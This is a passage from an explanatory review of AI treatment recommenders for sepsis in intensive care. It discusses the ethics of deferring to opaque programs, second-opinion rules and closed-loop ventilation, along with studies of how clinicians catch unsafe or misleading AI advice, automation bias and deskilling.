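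The viewpoint also describes how the training data can favour more treatment. Most historical datasets are built on the assumption that sepsis is reversible, and they label every death as a failure. A program trained on them cannot represent a peaceful death as a good outcome. Doctors' earlier decisions also distort the records. If a doctor stops treatment because the patient seems certain to die, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Komorowski and colleagues ask whether, in some of these cases, the doctor correctly recognised that the patient was dying, which the outcome alone cannot show.

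Some have suggested that AI could identify patients who would gain little from more treatment, so that doctors talk to families sooner about the aims of care. However, this could create new self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program predicts 100 patients will die, and 90 of them would die even with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, every patient dies. The program then appears to have been right every time, and the records don't show that ten of the patients could have lived.

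Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a useful system could lead to the deaths of patients with reversible sepsis, while using it indiscriminately could prolong the suffering of others. They conclude that any AI used in end-of-life decisions must remain a "subordinate tool" that serves human judgement and shared decision-making. Their article is an opinion piece and does not estimate how many deaths from sepsis fit Illich's description. Even if few do, someone still has to establish whether a given patient wants survival above all else before a program built to maximise survival can give useful advice.

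### Reasons for a treatment

Another argument concerns what a doctor owes to the patient:

1. A doctor must be able to justify a treatment to the patient or surrogate.
2. A justification consists of reasons that other people can examine and dispute.
3. An opaque program gives a recommendation without such reasons.

A doctor therefore cannot justify a treatment just by citing the program, and must reach a judgement of their own.

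Pozzi and colleagues discuss an example from Grote and Berens (2020), in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree about a possible skin cancer and are about equally confident. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, the dermatologist cannot tell how much to trust it. Grote and Berens thought deferring to the algorithm could seem reasonable, since it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, write that Grote and Berens also accepted that a lack of explanation can be a bigger ethical problem than a lack of precision.

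The usual reply is that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because it seemed obvious that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong. Experienced doctors, too, often cannot say exactly what led them to a conclusion. On this view, it matters more to test whether a program works than to explain how it works.

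The reply refutes the case for a general ban on unexplained tools, but it gives little support to a program that nobody has properly tested. Decades of use and research support aspirin and lithium, whereas only estimates from past records supported the AI Clinician. Testing a policy also differs from testing a drug, because a trial could show that the AI Clinician's policy as a whole saves lives on average even if its advice in one rare patient state is dangerous. A doctor who receives a strange recommendation would still want a reason that applies to the patient being treated.

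Doctors can often explain the reason for a treatment themselves. If the program recommends noradrenaline for the woman with sepsis, the doctor can tell her daughter that the blood pressure is still low after two litres of fluid and that more fluid could strain her mother's heart. That explanation fully justifies the treatment without relying on how the program works. The difficulty arises when the doctor's own reasons favour fluid and the program still recommends noradrenaline.

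Even imperfect explanations of the program may help at that point. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations of how a program works can still help clinicians justify decisions they based on its output. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. That distinction makes sense if a doctor can supply the missing reasons, because a device that acts alone has nobody to supply them.

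### The case for following a better program

If a large trial showed that more patients survived when their doctors followed a program, a doctor who overruled it without a good reason would on average leave the patient worse off. Bjerring and Busch, two philosophers whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, argue that doctors would then have an epistemic duty to align their verdict with that of the superior system. They accept that a doctor's practical experience could excuse a departure from the advice, and they warn that deferring in this way would conflict with patient-centred medicine. Kempt and Nagel make a related point about diagnosis, arguing that refusing to use more accurate systems would mean accepting worse results merely because nobody had worked out a justified procedure for using them.

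The more accurate a program is, the more selective a doctor must be for the power to overrule it to benefit patients. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and that overruling wrong advice always leads to the right treatment. A doctor who overrules 60 of the wrong recommendations and 50 of the right ones raises the number of correct decisions to 910, but one who overrules 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones lowers it to 870. To avoid doing harm, a doctor must overrule wrong advice at a rate at least nine times that for right advice. If the program is right 99% of the time, the ratio rises to 99.

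The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, but one recommendation to stop a vasopressor in a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing could do more harm than dozens of slightly wrong fluid doses. A doctor who catches the dangerous mistakes may be worth having even if they also reject much sound advice. This suggests doctors should concentrate on extreme recommendations and interfere less with small adjustments.

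There is also little evidence so far that AI outperforms doctors in practice or that overruling it causes harm. Pozzi and colleagues think that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and no trial has yet shown that a sepsis dose recommender saves lives. To illustrate the danger of overruling, they use a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, in which a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They note that few similar incidents with medical AI have been documented.

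Even if a trial showed that patients did better under the program than under doctors working without it, that might not settle whether doctors should keep the final decision, because doctors working with the program might do better still. To find out whether letting doctors overrule the program leads to more deaths, researchers would have to compare doctors who were free to reject its advice with doctors who had to follow it. Few ethics committees would approve such a trial for a new system.

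Another argument for following a program is that it would treat similar patients alike. Fluid treatment for sepsis varies widely, partly because patients differ but probably also because treatment depends on who is on duty. Differences that depend only on who is on duty are hard to defend, and a program could reduce them.

Uniformity also has drawbacks. A fault in a widely used program could affect patients in every hospital that has it, while one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. Variation in treatment also made it possible to train these programs. If doctors had always given the same dose to patients in the same state, the records would contain no other doses to compare it with. If all doctors followed one program, later programs would have much less to learn from. Where trials have found no difference between two strategies, as with fluid and early vasopressors, choosing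 one for everybody would make care more consistent without necessarily improving survival.

A more practical objection is that calling a program an aid may disguise what it does. A doctor makes a decision only if they have a realistic chance to decide otherwise, and a hurried round may not give them one. A doctor who approves a dose without time to check it gives little more than formal approval. This may be worse than open automation, because the makers of a so-called aid can rely on a check that does not take place. The makers of an automatic device know that nobody will approve each step, so they have to build in limits and alarms. A hospital that cannot give doctors time to question the advice should require the same safeguards as it would for an automatic device, though this does not mean that the program should act alone.

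### When the doctor and the program disagree

Doctors already have a way to handle disagreement with each other. Kempt and Nagel treat a second opinion as a disagreement between peers, meaning experts of similar standing who have seen the same evidence. If a colleague disagrees, the doctor in charge should become less confident, and the two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to collect more evidence.

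When the second opinion comes from a program, the doctor's reasons cannot change it, because the output depends only on the data. Kempt and Nagel argue that this places an unfair burden on the doctor, who can neither confirm the program's result nor fully explain why it is wrong. They compare the program to a reliable colleague who disagrees with the doctor and then dies before explaining why. In their view, the doctor could not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

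They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis first, and if the program's diagnosis differs, another doctor must give an opinion. They admit that this gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. They also allow an exception for places with no doctors, where they think the need for care outweighs the worry about responsibility.

The rule could improve accuracy considerably under favourable conditions. Suppose a doctor and a program each choose correctly between two treatments 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). They disagree in the other 32% of cases, and each is equally likely to be right. If a second doctor, also independent and right 80% of the time, settles those cases, the share of correct decisions rises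 from 80% to about 90%.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) reply in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. A doctor and a program might reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both could be wrong. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to require another doctor in every case, which would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI.

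The calculation suggests that they go too far, since agreement between independent judges is a good reason for confidence. But their worry becomes serious if the judges are not independent. If the program and the doctor made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree and still be right only 80% of the time. Shared mistakes are plausible in sepsis because the programs learn from records of doctors' past treatment. If doctors almost always gave more fluid when urine output fell, the records would contain few patients who did not receive it, and the program would have little evidence against the habit. Pozzi and colleagues call it "false confirmation" when the doctor and the program agree on a mistake and the doctor becomes more confident in it.

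The order in which the doctor and the program give their opinions also matters. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) anticipate that some doctors will ask the program first and work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. The two opinions would then no longer be independent, so agreement between them would add very little support for the diagnosis. They suggest a program that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics.

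Their rule is harder to apply to treatment in intensive care. Two diagnoses often either match or differ, but doses vary continuously, so a hospital would have to decide how large a gap counts as disagreement. The rule could also require many second opinions. A unit with 12 patients and a recommendation for each every four hours would receive 72 a day. If 32% of them led to disagreement, as in the example, the unit would need about 23 second opinions a day, some in the middle of the night. Pozzi and colleagues add that waiting for a colleague could harm a patient who needs prompt treatment, and that the colleague might recommend yet another option.

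They prefer to ask what the disagreement is about. Suppose the program recommends more fluid for the woman with sepsis and the doctor wants to start noradrenaline. If an ultrasound scan shows fluid on her lungs and the program did not have the scan, the doctor has good grounds to overrule the advice. If they disagree about how to weigh the risk to her kidneys against the risk to her heart, a colleague may be able to help. If the program's reward favours survival above all else and the woman would not have wanted that, her daughter is the person to ask. To tell these cases apart, the doctor needs to know which data the program used and what it was rewarded for.

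In the blood clot example, Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor might take the program's advice into account and settle on a short course of treatment. This compromise exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding and may treat the clot less thoroughly than a full course, so it is not automatically safer than either of the original plans.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for all disagreements because their causes vary so much. Their position is reasonable as philosophy, but it leaves a tired doctor with the same open-ended discretion that they criticise in the official guidance. A hospital could adopt a modest version of the second-opinion rule, in which the doctor calls a colleague only when the disagreement is large, the decision is hard to reverse and the patient can safely wait.

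### Ventilators that already act alone

Requiring a clinician to approve every change to a critically ill patient's treatment would rule out closed-loop ventilation. The automated ventilator INTELLiVENT-ASV makes such changes throughout the day. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical appraisal of a trial of the device, explains that staff first choose a preset that suits the patient's condition. For a patient with normal lungs, the machine aims to keep blood oxygen saturation between 92% and 96% and exhaled carbon dioxide within a set range. The targets are stricter for a patient with a brain injury. The machine then adjusts the size and rate of breaths, the oxygen and, in most patients, the pressure that keeps the lungs open. It also reduces its support step by step to test whether the patient can breathe alone, and restores it if the patient struggles. Staff can override the settings at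 any time, and they decide when to remove the breathing tube.

The argument for automation is that a patient's breathing changes constantly while staff adjust the machine only from time to time. Critical Care Reviews notes that patients can therefore spend time outside their targets, or receive more support than they still need.

The ACTiVE trial, reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), tested whether automation improves outcomes. Researchers in seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomly assigned 1,514 adults to the automated ventilator or to conventional ventilation under a strict protocol. They analysed 1,201, and The Bottom Line attributes the exclusions to missing written consent. The main outcome was the number of days, out of the first 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator.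 The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 days without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some secondary results favoured the machine. In the automated group, 16.0% of patients had a severe lack of oxygen and 14.4% needed rescue treatment, mainly being turned face down, compared with 21.1% and 20.3% in the conventional group. Neither difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The quality of ventilation was better in the automated group, but The Bottom Line points out that only 13% of patients had enough data for that analysis. The conventional group also received unusually attentive care, so automation might help more in units with fewer staff.

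In the automated ventilation trial, 37.2% of the automated group had died by day 28, compared with 36.5% of the conventional group. The plausible range ran from a 14% lower death rate with automation to a 25% higher one. The trial gives no sign of a large harm, but it was designed to detect a benefit and cannot rule out a moderate increase in deaths. The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation is therefore a little too strong. Still, the trial is much better evidence than exists for any sepsis dose recommender, and it shows that a device can manage thousands of small adjustments with results not obviously worse than those of expert staff.

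Quick feedback is one of several reasons this task is easier to automate than the choice between fluid and a vasopressor. The machine can usually reverse a mistaken change, but doctors cannot easily remove a litre of fluid once it has leaked into the lungs. Doctors also broadly agree on its targets, while trials have not established which fluid strategy is better or for whom.

Most importantly, the staff set the goals. They choose the oxygen range and decide with the patient or family whether to continue ventilation. People still make the decisions that depend on values, so the argument from values is compatible with automated ventilation. But automated ventilation is a counterexample to the claim that a clinician must approve each step towards a goal that people have chosen.

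Some parts of sepsis treatment resemble ventilation in this respect. A pump that adjusted noradrenaline to keep the woman's blood pressure at 65 would get feedback within minutes, could correct most of its mistakes and would work to a target her doctor had set. Its developers would still have to prove it was safe, including when a sensor failed or a drip was blocked. But the pump could not determine whether 65 was right for someone with her history of high blood pressure, whether she needed fluid instead, or whether she would have wanted treatment to continue.

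## How intensive care staff respond to AI advice

A doctor's power to overrule a program protects patients only if the doctor uses it at the right times. Programs that recommend doses for sepsis have hardly been used on patients, so researchers have studied how staff respond to AI advice mainly with mannequins, old case records and questionnaires. Two experiments tested intensive care staff on sepsis treatment. The best evidence on over-reliance comes from studies of diagnosis, and the evidence on loss of skill comes from studies of colonoscopy.

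### Unsafe doses in a simulated unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Komorowski, who helped develop the AI Clinician, was on the team. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis in turn, as on a ward round. The patient was a mannequin that the doctor could examine, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note beside it. A researcher played the bedside nurse.

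The doctor first prescribed hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline. A screen then displayed the program's recommended doses, and the doctor prescribed again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. This question let them distinguish advice the doctor merely disagreed with from advice the doctor thought dangerous.

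The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but told the doctors that they came from a program that had done well on past records and that nobody had tested on current patients. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to increase vasopressor steeply for a patient with leaking, infected heart valves and high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the program.

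The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where doctors let the advice through and asked for a senior opinion. The simulation had no senior colleague to answer these requests, so the higher figure assumes that a senior colleague would have rejected the dose.

Without that help, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. In the 12-patient unit imagined earlier, doctors would see 72 recommendations a day. If one in 100 were unsafe and doctors missed 17% of those, an unsafe dose would get through about every eight days.

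The 29% matters too because, by the earlier calculation, doctors improve on a program that is right 90% of the time only if they reject wrong advice at least nine times as often as right advice. In the simulation, they rejected unsafe advice about three times as often as safe advice. Assuming every safe recommendation was right and every unsafe one wrong, these doctors would have made more correct decisions than the program only if the program was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

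That comparison is too harsh on the doctors, because several different doses can be safe for the same patient. A doctor who stops one safe dose and gives another has done no obvious harm. The doctors' own first prescriptions also varied widely, even with the same information. The unsafe doses were extreme enough that catching one could outweigh many needless rejections.

Doctors who reject a recommendation may still be influenced by it. After seeing the advice, the doctors changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 cases. Festor and colleagues measured this influence by dividing the change in a doctor's dose by the gap between the first dose and the recommended one. For example, a doctor who planned 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.20 would score 0.25. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

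In absolute terms, vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted by 40 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and by 80 after safe advice. Some doctors may therefore have refused an extreme vasopressor dose but still moved towards it. The doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

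### Which doctors caught the mistakes

No characteristic of the doctors significantly predicted who would stop unsafe advice. Doctors with at least five years of intensive care experience stopped 83% of it, and less experienced doctors stopped 79%. Experience with AI research made no detectable difference. Doctors who missed the most unsafe advice had started with doses further from the group average, but this link could also be due to chance. With only 38 doctors and two unsafe recommendations each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

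Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, the clearest difference between the two groups. Juniors either refused or asked for a second opinion on 94% of the unsafe advice, and seniors did so on 91%. Whether less experienced doctors make safe decisions may therefore depend on whether someone senior is available, including at night.

Doctors also asked for a second opinion more often after unsafe advice (57%) than before any advice (40%) or after safe advice (36%). In the unit with 72 recommendations a day, a rate of 36% would mean about 26 requests a day even if all the advice were safe, which is close to the 23 a day estimated earlier for Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. Doctors would probably ask less often in practice, because a request in the simulation took no effort and did not wake a colleague.

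In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and allowed an unsafe recommendation they had just stopped. If 83% of the doctors had stopped it at first, then two of those roughly 32 doctors gave way.

Most doctors resisted this pressure, but it was fairly mild because the nurse was a stranger reading from a script and had no authority over them. A consultant who liked the program might persuade more of them. The experiment also doesn't show how often a nurse could talk a doctor out of following bad advice, which may be the more useful effect in practice.

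Several features of the simulation probably made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be in a real unit. The doctors had about seven minutes per patient and no pressure to hurry, whereas the typical German morning round allows 4.3 minutes. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the researchers asked the doctors every time whether to stop them. A doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible doses in a row and gets no such prompt may be less alert. The doctors also chose a dose before seeing the advice, which may have helped. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI when its suggestion came first.

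Other features made the task harder or less familiar. Intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the drip, but here they had to name an exact dose. They also could not use advanced heart monitoring or return an hour later to see how the patient had responded.

The most important limitation is that the mistakes were extreme doses. Festor and colleagues chose these because nobody knows the correct dose for a patient with sepsis, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the proportion of mistakes stopped. Simple dose limits in the software could catch many of the same mistakes. Doctors are needed more for advice that looks reasonable but is wrong for the patient, such as another litre of fluid for a woman whose weak heart cannot cope with it. The simulation provides little evidence about how often doctors would notice that kind of mistake.

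### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied advice open to reasonable disagreement. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from the same Boston hospital and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system. Fifteen were senior physicians, and the others were doctors in specialist training or advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions in these units.

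Each participant joined a video call and worked through four real sepsis cases from the database, thinking aloud. They decided the first case without AI and the other three with an AI recommendation, which came with more supporting information in the later cases. For both fluid and vasopressor, they chose to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers had picked moments when the program's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

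When participants saw the program's advice, they chose the same treatment as the program about 42% of the time. Without seeing any advice, they matched it 33% of the time, so most of the agreement was probably coincidence. The researchers judged from the recordings that the advice made no difference to 45 of the 72 decisions, and that participants completely changed their plan to match it in only 12.

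Seven participants ignored the program throughout. In one case, it recommended a vasopressor and 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours for a 39-year-old woman with diabetes. A senior physician instead wanted to give her much more fluid and no vasopressor, suspecting that she was short of fluid because high blood sugar makes patients pass more urine.

Two participants accepted at least part of the advice every time. One of them, a senior physician, saw a chart that ranked five treatments by score. After learning that a higher score meant better outcomes, the physician decided to "go with that" and said the data looked pretty good. The scores were the program's own estimates from past records, so they had all the weaknesses of the original AI Clinician.

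The largest group, 12 participants, negotiated, accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing others. One was advised to give fluid and start noradrenaline together, but planned to give the fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Another welcomed a specific fluid dose because it meant "one less decision" once they agreed with the general approach. Even the negotiators made half of their decisions without influence from the program.

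The other three participants either accepted a recommendation in full or rejected it, depending on how sure they were. One followed the program in a case they felt ambivalent about, then rejected a noradrenaline dose of 0.25 micrograms in another.

Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because clinicians who negotiated considered a range of treatments and could use what they knew about the patient. That is plausible, but the study cannot show that negotiating leads to better care, because nobody knows which treatment was right in these cases. Combining parts of two sensible plans can also be worse than following either one, for instance if a doctor accepts a recommendation to stop fluid but rejects the vasopressor that was supposed to replace it.

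Negotiation also makes programs harder to evaluate. If a doctor gives the recommended vasopressor two hours late and at half the dose, researchers have to decide whether the doctor followed the advice. If they count only acceptance and rejection in a trial, they could misjudge how the program affected patients.

The advice may also have moved people away from standard treatment without persuading them to adopt the program's choice. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched what most of the senior physicians chose. With AI, that fell to 50%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Only six of the 36 decisions that departed from the majority with AI fully matched the program's advice. If the drop is real, a program could alter treatment in ways that neither its developers nor the doctors intended.

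Some of the scepticism came from faults in the advice. One physician compared the program's small fluid doses to "sprinkling water on her". The doses were small because the program's dose levels were based on past four-hour totals, most of which were low. Another physician began "rapidly losing faith" when the program recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. Critics of the original AI Clinician had warned that averaging over four hours could produce this kind of advice. Eleven participants wanted information that the program lacked, such as the results of a bedside ultrasound scan or of raising the patient's legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart would help.

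These reactions support the argument that the doctor has information the program lacks. But to check the advice usefully, doctors must also distinguish good advice from bad, and participants tended to bring the same level of trust or scepticism to every patient. As in the London simulation, experience did not explain the differences between participants. Both participants who always accepted some of the advice were senior physicians. A patient's treatment could therefore depend on whether the doctor on duty generally likes such programs.

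### Mistakes that look plausible

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial of advice with mistakes that were harder to recognise. The trial concerned diagnosis with a chatbot, not treatment in intensive care. Researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical sources.

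The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive the chatbot's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Three of the six recommendations given to the flawed-advice group were sound, so the harm to doctors' performance in the other three cases may have been about twice the average across all six.

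Over-reliance may not explain all of the difference, however. Doctors in the flawed group also went without good advice in three cases, so they would probably have scored lower than the other group even if they had ignored every error. A third group working without the chatbot would have shown how much the errors lowered doctors' scores compared with working alone. The trial does establish that the quality of the advice still affected doctors after 20 hours of training. In a later experiment with 72 trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, those who also saw cues about the chatbot's accuracy scored higher.

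The Pakistani doctors seem to have been easier to mislead than the London ones, and the type of mistake may explain much of the difference. An experienced doctor can recognise an extreme dose of noradrenaline at a glance. A false diagnosis with fluent supporting arguments takes more work to refute, and a doctor who consults the chatbot early may never form an independent view. A general chatbot advising on sepsis treatment could present a wrong choice between fluid and a vasopressor just as persuasively. No experiment of this kind has tested whether intensive care doctors would notice such an error, so the 14-point figure is not an estimate for them.

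### What staff say about AI

Surveys and interviews are more reassuring, because the staff in them are cautious, check everything and want to make the final decision. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta early in 2025. Thirty-nine worked in intensive care and most of the others in emergency departments. Of the 57, 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients and 44% said they would for critically ill patients in intensive care. With so few respondents, the true figure for intensive care could plausibly be from 32% to 57%.

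This drop in trust makes sense if a mistake is more dangerous in a sicker patient. What the clinicians in Atlanta said also fits what Sivaraman and colleagues observed when other clinicians had to choose a treatment. The negotiators in that study were more willing to accept unexpected advice for patients who looked stable than for those who were getting worse.

The answers were less consistent when the Atlanta researchers asked about particular decisions. They gave five clinicians a case of septic shock and asked where AI might help. The clinicians were sceptical about using it for the first dose of fluid and for antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, which largely follow standard protocols. They were more open to using it for later fluid and for choosing a vasopressor, provided that they trusted the data. So clinicians may distrust AI more when a patient is critically ill and yet want its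 help most with the difficult decisions such patients need, though five people are too few to establish this.

More survey respondents wanted AI to help select antibiotics than to recommend doses. When they could choose as many uses as they liked, 41 chose antibiotic selection, 24 chose fluid management and 18 chose vasopressors. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical work. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, and several of the researchers were involved in a trial of an AI alert about the type of fluid to give.

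Nurses describe an even stricter habit of checking. Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, held seven focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed imagined situations, including one in which AI gave persuasive but misleading advice, and said they would compare any recommendation with the monitor and then reassess the patient. One said they would hardly obey a program when "we do not directly follow even what doctors say". The nurses welcomed help with paperwork, reminders and moving patients, as long as a nurse remained in control.

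The nurses were predicting their own behaviour, and 92% of them had never or only rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. Few people would tell a group of colleagues that they expect to follow a computer's advice without checking it. Nobody has observed how these nurses respond to a real recommendation at the end of a long shift.

Clinicians' observed behaviour has not always matched such statements. In the London simulation, eye-tracking showed that doctors looked no more at the patient, monitor or chart after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and the dose was extreme, but the nurses had described reassessing the patient. In the American experiment, participants rated the advice as more useful when it came with an explanation, but they followed it no more often. A hospital that judged a program by staff ratings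 could therefore wrongly conclude that a more popular version changes care.

Awareness of the danger of over-reliance on AI may not protect clinicians much. In the Atlanta survey, 79% agreed that over-reliance puts patients at risk. The doctors in Pakistan had spent part of their training on the limits of chatbots, and many would probably have agreed too. None of these studies measured both stated caution and response to wrong advice in the same people, so it is unknown whether the clinicians who express the most concern are better at catching mistakes.

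The nurses' accounts point to a safeguard that neither sepsis experiment tested. A bedside nurse usually adjusts the vasopressor and may be the last person to see a dose before the patient receives it. If nurses question doctors' orders as readily as those in Istanbul say they do, some of the unsafe doses that doctors missed in London would not have reached a real patient. One of the experiments did include a nurse, but the nurse was played by an actor who pressed the doctor to make the wrong choice.

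### Loss of skill

All of these experiments tested clinicians who had learned to treat patients without the program. If years of following its advice weakened their ability to choose a dose themselves, they would become worse at recognising a bad one. The decline could go unnoticed while the program worked well.

The best-known evidence that this can happen quickly comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 patients at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

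Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The association remained in an analysis that also took account of the patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune reporter Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

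The study was observational, and its authors stressed the limits of that design, according to a media release published by Scimex. Different patients were examined before and after the software became available, and once it was available, doctors had to examine some patients with it and others without. If they tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex would remove only part of that difference.

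Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when it was off, because they had grown used to a program that marked suspicious areas. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Less careful searching would still harm patients, but a reminder or a change in routine might correct it, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

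Other research on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. An editorial on a separate study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings a "reassuring signal". Doctors could plausibly learn from software that repeatedly shows them what they missed. Budzyń and colleagues had considered both possibilities when they planned their work, because psychological studies outside medicine suggested that AI could either train its users or erode their abilities.

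The studies of dose advice in intensive care offer no comparable evidence, because the London and American experiments each tested clinicians in a single session and so could not detect a change over time. One intensive care doctor interviewed in Atlanta described being less skilled at examining patients than their predecessors, and said the next generation was worse still. This is one person's impression, and the decline the doctor described began before AI advice was common.

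A direct repeat of the Polish study would be difficult, because it would need units that had used a dose recommender routinely, and the review by Berkhout and colleagues found no intensive care model in routine use up to mid-2024. Intensive care also lacks a measure as simple as counting adenomas, because good doctors differ over doses and a change in prescribing would not prove a loss of skill. Researchers could instead run a simulation like the London one before a unit adopted a program and again a year later, to see whether doctors still stopped as many unsafe doses. Many staff already work with automated ventilators, so a similar test could be run sooner to see whether those who use them every day can still set a conventional ventilator well.

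## Which forms of advice support independent judgement

In the experiments on intensive care staff, neither experience nor seniority reliably predicted who would catch bad advice. Researchers have therefore tried changing the advice. Some added explanations so doctors could see where the program's reasoning went wrong. Others replaced a single recommendation with a list of options, or made doctors choose a treatment before seeing the program's recommendation.

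### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let a doctor check the program's advice as they would a colleague's. If a dose looks odd, the doctor can read why the program chose it and reject it if the reasoning is flawed. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations change what doctors prescribe. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors read the records of real patients with sepsis on a computer and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients, the first four for practice. Some records came with no advice, some with a chart of the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, some with the AI Clinician's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under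 different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses.

The recommendation alone moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors without advice prescribed, compared with 85 when it came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The chart of other doctors' doses had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient, with or without an explanation. They rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

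The explanation was weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the group that the AI Clinician had chosen. This told doctors why the program had put the patient in that group, but not why the dose was right for the group, so a doctor who suspected that the dose was too high could not use the list to check. Several participants said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

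The experiment also measured how much the program influenced doctors, not how good their decisions were, because nobody knew the correct doses. An explanation that made doctors follow the program more closely would not have been an improvement if the program was wrong.

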